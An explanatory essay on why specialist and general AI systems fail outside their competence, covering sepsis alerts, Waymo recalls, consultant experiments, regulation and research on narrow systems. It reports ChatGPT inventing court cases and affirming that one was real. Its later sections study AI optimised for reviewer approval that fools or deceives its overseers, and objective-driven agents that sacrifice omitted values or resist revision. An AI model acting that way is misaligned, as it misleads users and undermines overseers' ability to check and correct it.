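Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure deaths or other effects on patients, so the harm from missed cases and wasted attention is unknown. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

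### Robotaxis, floodwater and school buses

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It slowed but drove into the water, which swept it away. Nobody was injured, and Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles (The Washington Times, 2026).

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a mandatory company filing published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo's cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after "detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". This wording implies that the software could represent and recognise a flooded lane. In the terms used for MYCIN, it had the concept but lacked the right response.

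While it worked on a permanent repair, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where and when its cars could drive and updated their maps, according to NHTSA. These limits narrowed the system's design scope. The car had presumably been driving within the old limits, since Waymo would otherwise have had little reason to tighten them, so the written scope had been wider than the conditions the car could handle.

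Waymo's trouble with school buses is harder to classify. Texas law forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped to load or unload children. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). School buses are a normal part of city traffic, so this failure was within the design scope. The cars had also recognised enough of the situation to stop or begin stopping.

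The software update didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus while students were getting on, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had first stopped, but after other vehicles passed the bus, the car's software prompted a remote operator to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The operator answered no, and the car drove on, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

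Unlike MYCIN, this system could refer a doubtful case to a person. It did so, and the person got it wrong. That was a human error, but perhaps not only that, because the software needed help with something most drivers can see for themselves. The other vehicles' behaviour may have contributed to its uncertainty. The preliminary account does not settle whether the system lacked experience of such scenes or made an ordinary error in recognising this one.

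The school district found the pattern and had reported more than 20 violations, and the Safety Board added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. So many similar violations in one city are unlikely to be isolated bad luck. But calculating an error rate would also require the number of stopped buses that the cars handled correctly.

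In another recall, the company's description allows for both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributes this to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first cause is a bad decision about a situation the software recognised. The second is a failure to recognise the situation, which weighing hazards more carefully would not fix.

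### A chatbot used as a legal search engine

OpenAI built ChatGPT to hold conversations and write fluent text. In early 2023, a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz used it to look for precedents for a client who was suing the airline Avianca. The chatbot cited several court decisions that did not exist, and when Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, it replied that it was. He told the court that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine.

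Avianca's lawyers noticed the problem when they couldn't find the decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Avianca's lawyers and the court had also spent time looking for cases that didn't exist.

ChatGPT's training text contained a great deal of law, but the version Schwartz used could not look anything up. It had learned how citations and judgments are written well enough to produce convincing ones. Like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discussed, the names and dates of cases cannot be worked out from a pattern, so inventing them was an ordinary error for a language model of that time. The error became serious because Schwartz used the model for a task that required a database.

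### Consultants on the wrong side of the frontier

Schwartz was working in his own profession, but his experience as a lawyer did not protect him. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, first reported in 2023. The researchers worked with senior staff at the firm to design two sets of realistic tasks. Pretests had shown that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, could do one set well and would probably go wrong on the other.

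The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it effectively. Their results affected their standing at the firm, so the consultants had good reason to try hard.

In the first set of tasks, 385 of the consultants had to develop a new shoe, in 18 steps from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the steps than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 32% higher on average.

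The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. Given the same materials, GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion.

Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction. Together, the two AI groups did 19 percentage points worse than the group without AI. The introduction may have lowered accuracy by encouraging people to rely on the model, but the difference between the two AI groups was only weakly significant, so it could be due to chance.

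The consultants with AI also spent 18–30% less time on the task, and their reports were more persuasive. Graders who did not know the right answer rated from 1 to 10 how clear and well argued each recommendation was. The average was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with the introduction as well. AI raised the ratings even among people who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged reports by the quality of their reasoning would therefore have been less likely to catch the mistake.

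The 19-point drop shows how much using a model can hurt performance on a task it is unsuited to. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers revised the task until GPT-4 struggled with it. They also tested a model from early 2023, and current models might well interpret the interviews correctly. The lasting result is that consultants who could solve the problem themselves often failed to notice when the model got it wrong.

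Dell'Acqua and colleagues retested the parts of the experiment that favoured AI by asking design students with footwear experience to rate the creativity of the shoe ideas. The AI groups still did better, but by 12–14%, compared with 30–34% in the main analysis. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the main one covers all 18 steps, but specialists may also have been harder to impress. This test didn't cover the brand task, where AI made performance worse.

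Dell'Acqua and colleagues also discuss other studies in which help from AI made some people's work worse, but the people it harmed differed between studies. In law school exams, weaker students improved a great deal with AI, while stronger students did worse. Among small-business owners in Kenya, AI advice helped the stronger ones and hurt the weaker ones. Because these tasks differed from the consultants' work, the results neither confirm nor contradict the size of the effect on consultants. They suggest, however, that skill alone does not reliably predict who will be misled.

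### How one right answer changes expectations

People usually decide which tasks to give a system after seeing it do other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this inference. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

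For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. An answer about physics might change what they expected in elementary mathematics, but not in Japanese literature. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later questions. They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. People's inferences were regular enough for a program to predict them fairly well from the text of the questions.

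These inferences affect how well a model performs in practice. An ordinary test uses a fixed set of questions, but a person chooses questions according to what they believe the model can do. If t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the performance of a model f in use is

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

where h(x|f) is the share of its work that consists of question x. A better model gives more right answers, which raises t. But it can also change h, by leading people to ask questions it can't answer.

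Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic, and every answer is right. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem naturally assumes that it can also do arithmetic and single-variable calculus. If the user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, only 67% of the answers are right, even though the second model can do everything the first can.

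Whether the second model is worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and a model gains 1 point for a right answer and loses c points for a wrong one. The first model scores 100 points. The second scores 200 − 100c, so it is better if c is below 1 and worse if c is above 1.

This pattern appeared when people's inferences were combined with the abilities of real models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models did better on the questions people would choose for them. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident about them after seeing only a few answers.

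The participants judged unnamed models from a single answer at a time, on questions from standard tests. Someone who uses one model every day has far more evidence and could learn where it fails. But even with experience, people may still assume that a model good at one task is good at others. In an experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

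### Judging a machine by human standards

People who can solve hard problems can nearly always solve easy ones, so we can reasonably infer the second ability from the first. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people make the same inference about machines. It measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people, but it was no more likely to fail on the ones people found hard than on the ones they found easy.

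The difficulty of these problems was irrelevant to how well ChatGPT 3.5 did on them, but participants still expected it to do worse on harder ones. Difficulty affected their predictions for ChatGPT about half as strongly as their predictions for a person. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one. These reactions would be sensible if they were judging a person.

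The researchers then gave people a chance to learn. Each participant assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or the AI, and saw whether each answer was right. The problems were labeled as one of two kinds. Humans got 78% of the easy kind and 23% of the hard kind right, while the AI got 66% of both right. Finally, the participants chose whether a human or the AI should do ten more problems of each kind.

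The best choice was to assign the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. This would get an average of 14.4 out of 20 right, compared with 13.2 for assigning everything to the AI and 10.1 for assigning everything to humans. When the researchers gave the AI a name and made it appear to type its answers, 34% of participants assigned it every problem. When they presented it as a black box, only 15% did, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that a friendly, humanlike design makes a system's limits harder to learn.

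In this example, relying too much on the AI was a much less serious mistake than refusing to use it at all. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the same habit can also lead people to trust a system too little. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. In some, Dewey had misread a question in a way a person might, and in others, in a way hardly any person would. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is an understandable mistake, while a list of baby food brands is not.

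Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. Yet trust fell 75% further after the odder mistakes. Of those who saw them, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so those who turned away because of an odd mistake may have given up a good source of advice.

The habit extends beyond judgements of difficulty. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. Their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Stronger models have since replaced the ones used in all these studies, and human standards would be a better guide to a model with fewer strange gaps in its abilities. But as long as such gaps remain, a user who relies on those standards will sometimes trust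 a model with tasks it does badly.

### Why one benchmark score misstates a system's value

A buyer with no false beliefs about a system can still choose badly by relying on its average score. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled why. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, arranges tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest ones. The true answers vary along the line like a random walk, so the system is reliable near a known point and least reliable halfway between two. For a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

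σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

which averages (b − a) / 6 over the whole gap.

A wide gap contains more tasks than a narrow one, so users encounter it more often. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If known points are scattered at random with an average of λ per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average gap around a user's task is 2/λ. This makes the expected error 1/(3λ), twice the figure calculated from the average gap. Doubling the number of known points halves the errors but leaves this ratio unchanged.

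Gans sets the value of using the system for a task at 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected error and q is the error at which using the system is no better than doing without it. A user who can't see where the gaps are should adopt the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ). If λ is 1 and q is 0.25, relying on the system for everything loses an average of 0.33 per task. A user who could see the expected error for each task and skipped those above 0.25 would gain an average of 0.26 from the same system, so good calibration can make a system worth using even if its accuracy doesn't improve.

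The doubling of the error assumes that the evaluator counts every gap once, however wide it is, so it would not apply to a benchmark that sampled tasks in the same proportions as users. A revised version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), emphasises differences in the mix of tasks. A system does worse in use than on a benchmark when an organisation's work is concentrated on the tasks that the system handles worst.

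The effect can be large. Suppose a benchmark consists mostly of drafting text, but a consulting firm choosing between two systems mostly needs to check figures against interview notes.

| | Share of benchmark | Share of firm's work | System A correct | System B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | 80% | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Checking figures | 20% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Average on the benchmark | | | 88% | 84% |
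| Average at the firm | | | 70.5% | 81.5% |

System A wins on the benchmark by 4 points and loses at the firm by 11. In symbols, if task type i makes up a share bᵢ of the benchmark and uᵢ of the firm's work, and the system's error rate on it is ℓᵢ, then

error in use − error on the benchmark = Σ (uᵢ − bᵢ) ℓᵢ

For System A, this is (0.3 − 0.8) × 5% + (0.7 − 0.2) × 40% = 17.5 percentage points, the difference between 88% and 70.5%.

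The same weights determine which improvements are worth making. A 10-point gain in System A's accuracy at checking figures would raise its benchmark score by 2 points and its accuracy at the firm by 7. Gans recommends that developers publish results for each category of task so that organisations can apply their own weights. He also suggests that organisations may benefit from auditing their own mix of tasks before they commit to a system. Wong and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to test the sepsis model on their own patients.

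This works only if the categories are narrow enough. A score for "checking figures" would not help the firm if System A were reliable on plain spreadsheets but failed whenever an interview changed their meaning, as GPT-4 did in the consultants' experiment. The weights can also change after the audit. Vafa and colleagues found that people's expectations of a model depend on what they have seen it do, so staff who are impressed by System A's drafting may start giving it more figures to check.

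## Should specialist systems be broadened or kept narrow on purpose?

A hospital whose sepsis alarm works badly for transplant patients can ask the developer to train the model on data from more of them, or it can stop using the alarm for that group. Retraining works only if someone has worked out what the model lacks, and excluding those patients works only if staff or software can identify them. Some researchers also defend narrow systems because they think a system with a smaller task or less knowledge is safer, even when a broader one would be more useful.

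### What it takes to broaden a system

More varied training data is the most direct remedy, and it has closed some of the gaps described earlier. For example, a weather model trained on strong storms in one ocean could forecast them in another. But the researchers knew which storms to add. A developer who doesn't suspect the scanner's mark might buy images from five more hospitals that use the same scanner in the same way, which wouldn't fix the problem.

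Testing also takes more work as a system broadens. Checking every combination of 10 patient groups, 5 scanners and 4 countries would take 200 tests, and adding 3 age bands would raise that to 600. In practice nobody runs them all, so a broader system usually has more untested conditions.

When examples are scarce, a developer can add a physical constraint instead. One common method penalises predictions that break a known law:

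loss = prediction error + w × (violation)²

For the cyclones, the violation could be the difference between the two sides of the wind equation, with w setting how much it counts. The penalty applies even to storms stronger than any in the data. But the equation holds only above the lowest layer of air, so a penalty at ground level would push the model towards the wrong winds. Whoever adds the penalty has to know both the law and where it stops holding, just as the researchers who fixed the orbit network already knew Newton's law. Legal work and much of medicine have no such equation to add.

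General-purpose models reduce the need to add each subject by hand. But Kriuk (2026) argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that people must still choose the data, the objective, the tests and the limits on use, and that this work has grown along with the models. Part of that growth surely comes from people using the models for more things, but breadth still brings extra work that accuracy scores don't measure.

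### Three ways to state a limit

If a developer can't close a gap, it can tell people where not to use the system. For automated vehicles, engineers specify an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions the driving system is designed for. It can cover road types, speeds, geographic areas, times of day and weather. The standard that defines the term, SAE International's J3016, also describes a level of automation at which the car needs no human backup within its domain. Such a car must bring itself to a safe state if it leaves the domain.

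Much of the enforcement therefore happens in the car's own software. A robotaxi can easily check whether a trip would leave its mapped area. Checking for a flooded road is much harder, because the car must recognise that the water is too deep, and it may be bad at that. US federal regulators do not approve these domains in advance, but they can investigate defects and seek recalls. California goes further and requires a company that wants a permit for driverless cars to state the domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it.

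US medical-device rules depend on a device's *intended use*, the purpose its maker conveys through labels, advertising and other statements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices for their stated use, and a company generally needs a new review before promoting a device for a substantially different use. If the company skips that review, the FDA can send a warning letter, seize products or go to court.

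These rules restrict what the company can claim much more than what the hospital can do. The FDA doesn't regulate how doctors practise, so a doctor may lawfully use a device in ways its label doesn't cover. The agency also doesn't infer a new intended use merely because the maker knows that doctors do this. For example, the rules don't make a diagnostic program cleared for adults reject a child's scan.

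The EU's AI Act also starts from the developer's statements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how this should work. The Act defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Evidence of that purpose comes from instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. A foreseeable use outside it counts as misuse.

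A system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk, a category with extra legal requirements. This category covers certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, and AI that is a safety component of some regulated products. The European Commission explains that providers classify their own systems under the supervision of national authorities. Those authorities can require a provider to correct a system or take it off the market.

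The high-risk rules have no enforcement record because they do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Standards bodies have also missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

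### A stated purpose for a model with many uses

All three approaches depend on someone being able to describe what a system is for. That is hard when customers use the same model to write code, plan holidays and ask about chest pain. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because customers could use them for a high-risk task. It sets out the argument that users define a tool's intended purpose by deciding what to do with it.

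That argument alone would give the provider little reason to set limits. The European Commission's draft puts more of the burden on the provider. If a company presents its model as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the company's other material promotes the excluded use. For example, terms that forbid ranking job applicants would not exclude that use if an advertisement showed a recruiter doing it.

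A business that changes the purpose of someone else's model can also take on the provider's duties. For example, a start-up could take them on by turning a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. However, the draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

This approach at least stops a company from advertising a use and disclaiming it in the small print. But a company can comply by describing the model's limits clearly and consistently, without making the model any less able or willing to do the excluded task.

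The US device rules have a similar weakness. A company that sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claims may fall outside them, even if many customers ask the chatbot about their symptoms. A small firm that sells a dedicated symptom checker may need a review, regardless of which product gives better advice.

Broadening specialist systems probably weakens driving rules less than rules in other fields, because driving rules apply to the car whichever model controls it. A general-purpose model that can interpret images might propose a manoeuvre for almost any street scene, so its answers would not show which scenes it cannot handle reliably. But the developer can still base the car's operating limits on the roads and weather in which it has tested the car.

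### Many services, each with a bounded task

Under these rules, people hold back a system that could do more. Developers could instead build the limits into how they organise AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed supplying broad capability through a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. One service would develop new ones, so if people needed something that no existing service offered, they could use AI tools to design, train and test a system for it. The collection could eventually cover almost everything without any single system having to pursue broad goals of its own.

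Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system receives a text, produces another and stops. Acquiring more computers, resisting changes or planning for next year would not improve the translation. He argues that optimising a system for such a task, with penalties for the time and computing power it uses, would keep it focused. A stable product with one purpose is also easier to test thoroughly before release.

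Drexler would limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge. A system that translates chemistry textbooks well must know chemistry, and one that translates novels needs some psychology and history. Under his proposal, MYCIN could have known about death, hospitals and dehydration while still only recommending treatment. The proposal therefore avoids much of the naivety that McCarthy complained about.

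He acknowledges that the same services could help people build dangerous agents or help bad actors directly, and he says researchers need to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent. He also leaves open how many tasks are as self-contained as translation. Broad knowledge may be harmless in a translator, but he warns that similar knowledge could be very dangerous in an autonomous company that pursued profit without constraint.

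Dividing work into services can also bring back the old gaps. One service might identify a bacterium, another choose the drug and a third manage fluids. If nobody thinks to call the third, a cholera patient gets the same fatal advice that MYCIN gave. A person or system needs enough general knowledge to determine which services a case requires.

Events since 2019 have supported part of the proposal. A single general-purpose model can translate, summarise and write code, so developers did not need a separate system for each service. But they often narrow its role through fine-tuning, instructions and restrictions on the tools it can use, which fits Drexler's distinction between knowledge and task. An instruction is a weaker limit than a missing ability, though, because a user may find a way around it. Models that work for hours or days as software agents are also much harder to limit than a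 translator.

### Systems that do not model people

Drexler thought that AI services could be safer if they could predict what people would approve of. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw a danger in that kind of knowledge. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), they called for more work on advanced systems that do not model people.

Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and the plan looks excellent to human reviewers. If the system has no model of people, the plan probably looks good because it is good, but a system that has learned what people approve of may have optimised the plan for approval. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the student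 knows.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of possible plans are good and reviewers approve 90% of those. If they also approve 5% of the bad plans, an approved plan has a 67% chance of being good (0.09 out of 0.135). If the system gets better at making bad plans look good, so that reviewers approve 40% of them, the chance falls to 20% (0.09 out of 0.45). Approval is then much weaker evidence that a plan is good, even though the reviewers are no less careful.

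Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. When reviewers reject a plan, developers will change the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may accidentally end up with a system that fools the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than optimisation inside the system.

The experiment with consultants gives the worry some support, since GPT-4 made even wrong recommendations more persuasive. But GPT-4 may have done this just by writing fluently, without any detailed model of the graders.

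The second argument is that bugs could do more harm in a system that models people. A programming error that reverses the objective of a system that solves abstract puzzles will make the system solve them badly. The same error in a system with an accurate model of human preferences could make it pursue what people most want to avoid. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system deceive its operators. And if the system cared about what people value, an outsider could threaten those things to influence it.

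Two further arguments are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and it might contain parts that act like agents with their own aims. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase the second risk only slightly.

They have serious reservations about their own proposal. It is unclear how to get much good from a system that has no model of what people want. It might prove theorems or design tiny machines, but someone would still have to turn those abilities into benefits. People would also have to specify every task explicitly, and they tend to leave out things they care about. Some information about people may get into the system anyway, since transit networks exist to carry them and even puzzles reflect something about whoever wrote them. Systems that model people may also perform better. They call their arguments indecisive, but suggest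 that developers decide early whether a system will model people, because it should do so either very well or not at all.

Weather models come close to meeting the proposal. Large language models are about as far from it as possible, since they are trained on human writing and often on human ratings too. The proposal excludes only one kind of knowledge, so it doesn't support keeping systems ignorant in general. A system could be expert in all of physics and chemistry and still meet the requirement.

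### A language model that knows only beams

Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) defend a much stricter kind of narrowness in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*. They borrow the word "monotropic" from a theory of autism according to which some people concentrate their attention on a few interests. They use it for a model that learns one well-defined field from verified data and is openly incompetent at everything else.

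One example of a specialist system is Mini-Enedina, a language model with only 37.5 million parameters that analyses bending, stress and fatigue in rotating shafts. It uses Timoshenko beam theory, which accounts for shear as well as bending. The researchers trained it from scratch on 60,000 problems in Portuguese. A program generated the problems and solved the equations, and only solutions that passed several checks went into the training data.

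On 6,000 new problems from the same generator, every answer passed the automated checks of structure and numbers. The model ended its answer in the right place on 97% of the easiest problems and all the intermediate ones, but on only 85% of the hardest, which have much longer answers.

When the researchers asked about history, literature or general physics, the model repeated itself and produced incoherent text. They acknowledge that this isn't a proper refusal, but a user would see at once that something was wrong, whereas MYCIN's cholera advice looked normal.

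This one small model is weak evidence for the researchers' general claim that specialisation makes AI more reliable. They did not compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same 60,000 problems, so they can't tell whether leaving out other subjects helped. No engineer reviewed the answers, and practising engineers may describe problems differently from the generator.

The off-topic questions were also very far from beams. A harder test would be a question about a flat plate, or about a shaft made of a material the theory doesn't cover. It could use nearly the same words as the training problems, and the model might answer with a plausible but wrong calculation. Leitão Filho and colleagues admit that the boundaries of a domain are often fuzzy.

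Other narrow systems suggest that narrow training doesn't generally make failures obvious. The weather model trained without major hurricanes produced ordinary-looking forecasts of a weakening storm. A classifier with only two possible answers can't produce gibberish. Mini-Enedina's failures were obvious partly because it writes free text, in which people can easily recognise nonsense.

The case for such a model depends heavily on what happens near the boundary. The researchers calculate expected harm as

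E[H] = Σ P(d) ε(d) H(d)

where P(d) is the share of questions from domain d, ε(d) is the error rate there and H(d) is the harm from each error. They assume that a narrow model makes almost no errors in its own domain and refuses everything else. The formula doesn't count the cost of a refusal, which sends the user elsewhere.

Suppose engineers ask 1,000 questions, 900 about beams and 100 about other things. Each unnoticed error adds 10 penalty points, and each obvious failure adds 1 because the engineer has to look elsewhere. A general model makes unnoticed errors on 3% of the beam questions and 20% of the others, which is 47 errors, or 470 points. A narrow model makes unnoticed errors on 1% of the beam questions and visibly fails on all the others, for a total of 90 + 100 = 190 points. But if 30 of the other questions are close enough to beams to get a convincing wrong answer, the narrow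 model's total rises to 90 + 300 + 70 = 460, only 10 points below the general model's.

Leitão Filho and colleagues suggest that a general model could send each question to the right specialist. That would restore breadth, but the general model would need to recognise which questions each specialist can handle. Keeping the specialists strictly separate also means that a model trained on beams gains nothing from what another has learned about plates. The researchers expect a model with a billion parameters trained only on structural mechanics to beat a general model a hundred times larger, but nobody has tested this yet.

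### When an objective leaves out something people value

A narrow system often has a narrow objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective includes only some of the features of the world that people value. In the model, these features all compete for limited resources, and the system optimises its objective as far as it can.

For example, suppose the designers of a delivery robot have a budget of 10 to divide between speed, x, and safety, y. The value to people is

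√x + √y, with x + y = 10

The square roots mean that each extra unit of speed or safety is worth less than the one before. An AI system that controls the budget starts with 1 unit of speed and 9 of safety, and is told only to maximise speed.

| Speed | Safety | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the system helps, because the robot was too slow. After the even split, each further gain in speed loses more value than it adds. The final value, 3.16, is lower than the starting value. A manager who reviewed only the first half would have concluded that the objective was working well.

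Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its score will be at its lowest possible level. If any safety remained, the system could trade a little of it for speed and get a higher score, so the state could not be final.

In this example the damage stops when safety reaches zero. A second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, pushing any feature far enough must lead to a state that is impossible or bad for people, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually lowers people's welfare below any given level. This could happen if extra speed brought smaller and smaller benefits while neglected maintenance did more and more damage.

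The paper gives the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the objective includes only two of these, whichever two they are, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

The theorems assume that an increase in any feature uses up resources. In practice, improving one feature sometimes improves another. A robot that crashes often will also deliver late, so an objective that includes only speed may still provide some safety. The results therefore don't show that every incomplete objective is harmful, and they have little bearing on a system that optimises only weakly or stops early.

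One remedy is to make the system keep the omitted features as they are. In the example, safety would stay at 9. This would prevent any loss, but also any improvement, because the whole budget is already in use. It would also be difficult for the system to protect features that nobody had listed. A simple minimum is easier to set. A rule that safety must not fall below 3 gives a value of 4.38, close to the best possible, but someone has to realize beforehand that safety matters.

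A second remedy is for people to keep revising the objective. At each stage, they ask which feature would add the most value for the resources it uses. In the example, one more unit adds about 1 / (2√x) for speed and 1 / (2√y) for safety. At the start these values are 0.5 and 0.17, so people should ask for more speed. When speed and safety are both 5, the two values are equal, and people should stop the system. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes things slowly enough for people to react and doesn't prevent them from revising its objective.

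These results count against one argument for narrow systems, that a small objective must be a safe one. They matter much more when a system with a narrow objective controls a large budget, a power grid or what millions of people read than they do for Mini-Enedina, which only writes out a calculation and can't move resources away from safety.

### Missing knowledge and missing rewards

A system can put all its resources into speed because it has no information about safety, or because it predicts accidents accurately but gets no reward for preventing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems cover both cases because they depend only on the system's objective.

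The first system needs both accident data and a reward for safety, while the second needs only a better objective. If developers give the first system only the data, it will still maximise speed, and they will have turned it into the second kind. If they add only the reward, it will have no way to tell which plans are safe.

When a system picks a dangerous plan, developers can look for the cause by asking it to predict the accidents that would follow from several plans. If its predictions are poor, it lacks knowledge. If they are good, the objective is the more likely cause, but the system may also not be using what it knows. Most of the chess networks described earlier contained information about the board that they apparently did not use to choose moves.

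More knowledge can make a bad objective more dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied agents that know their environment well and pursue a fixed objective based on outcomes. In their example, a robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it, with terrible results.

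They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Designers who tried to avoid this by improving the objective would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A yes-or-no comparison between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a million comparisons convey at most a million. Limiting the agent's capability is an alternative, and the researchers show that the right limit can produce good results as well as prevent disaster. In practice, developers would have to find that limit, and competitors might not keep to it.

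This is a stronger argument for limiting what a system can do than for limiting its knowledge. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents far more competent than MYCIN, which had too little knowledge to exploit a flaw in its objective, but also too little to predict that its cholera patient would die. More knowledge of what can go wrong usually improves a program that only gives advice. For an agent that can act on a large scale, that knowledge helps only if the agent's objective gives weight to the harm or its developers have limited what it can do.
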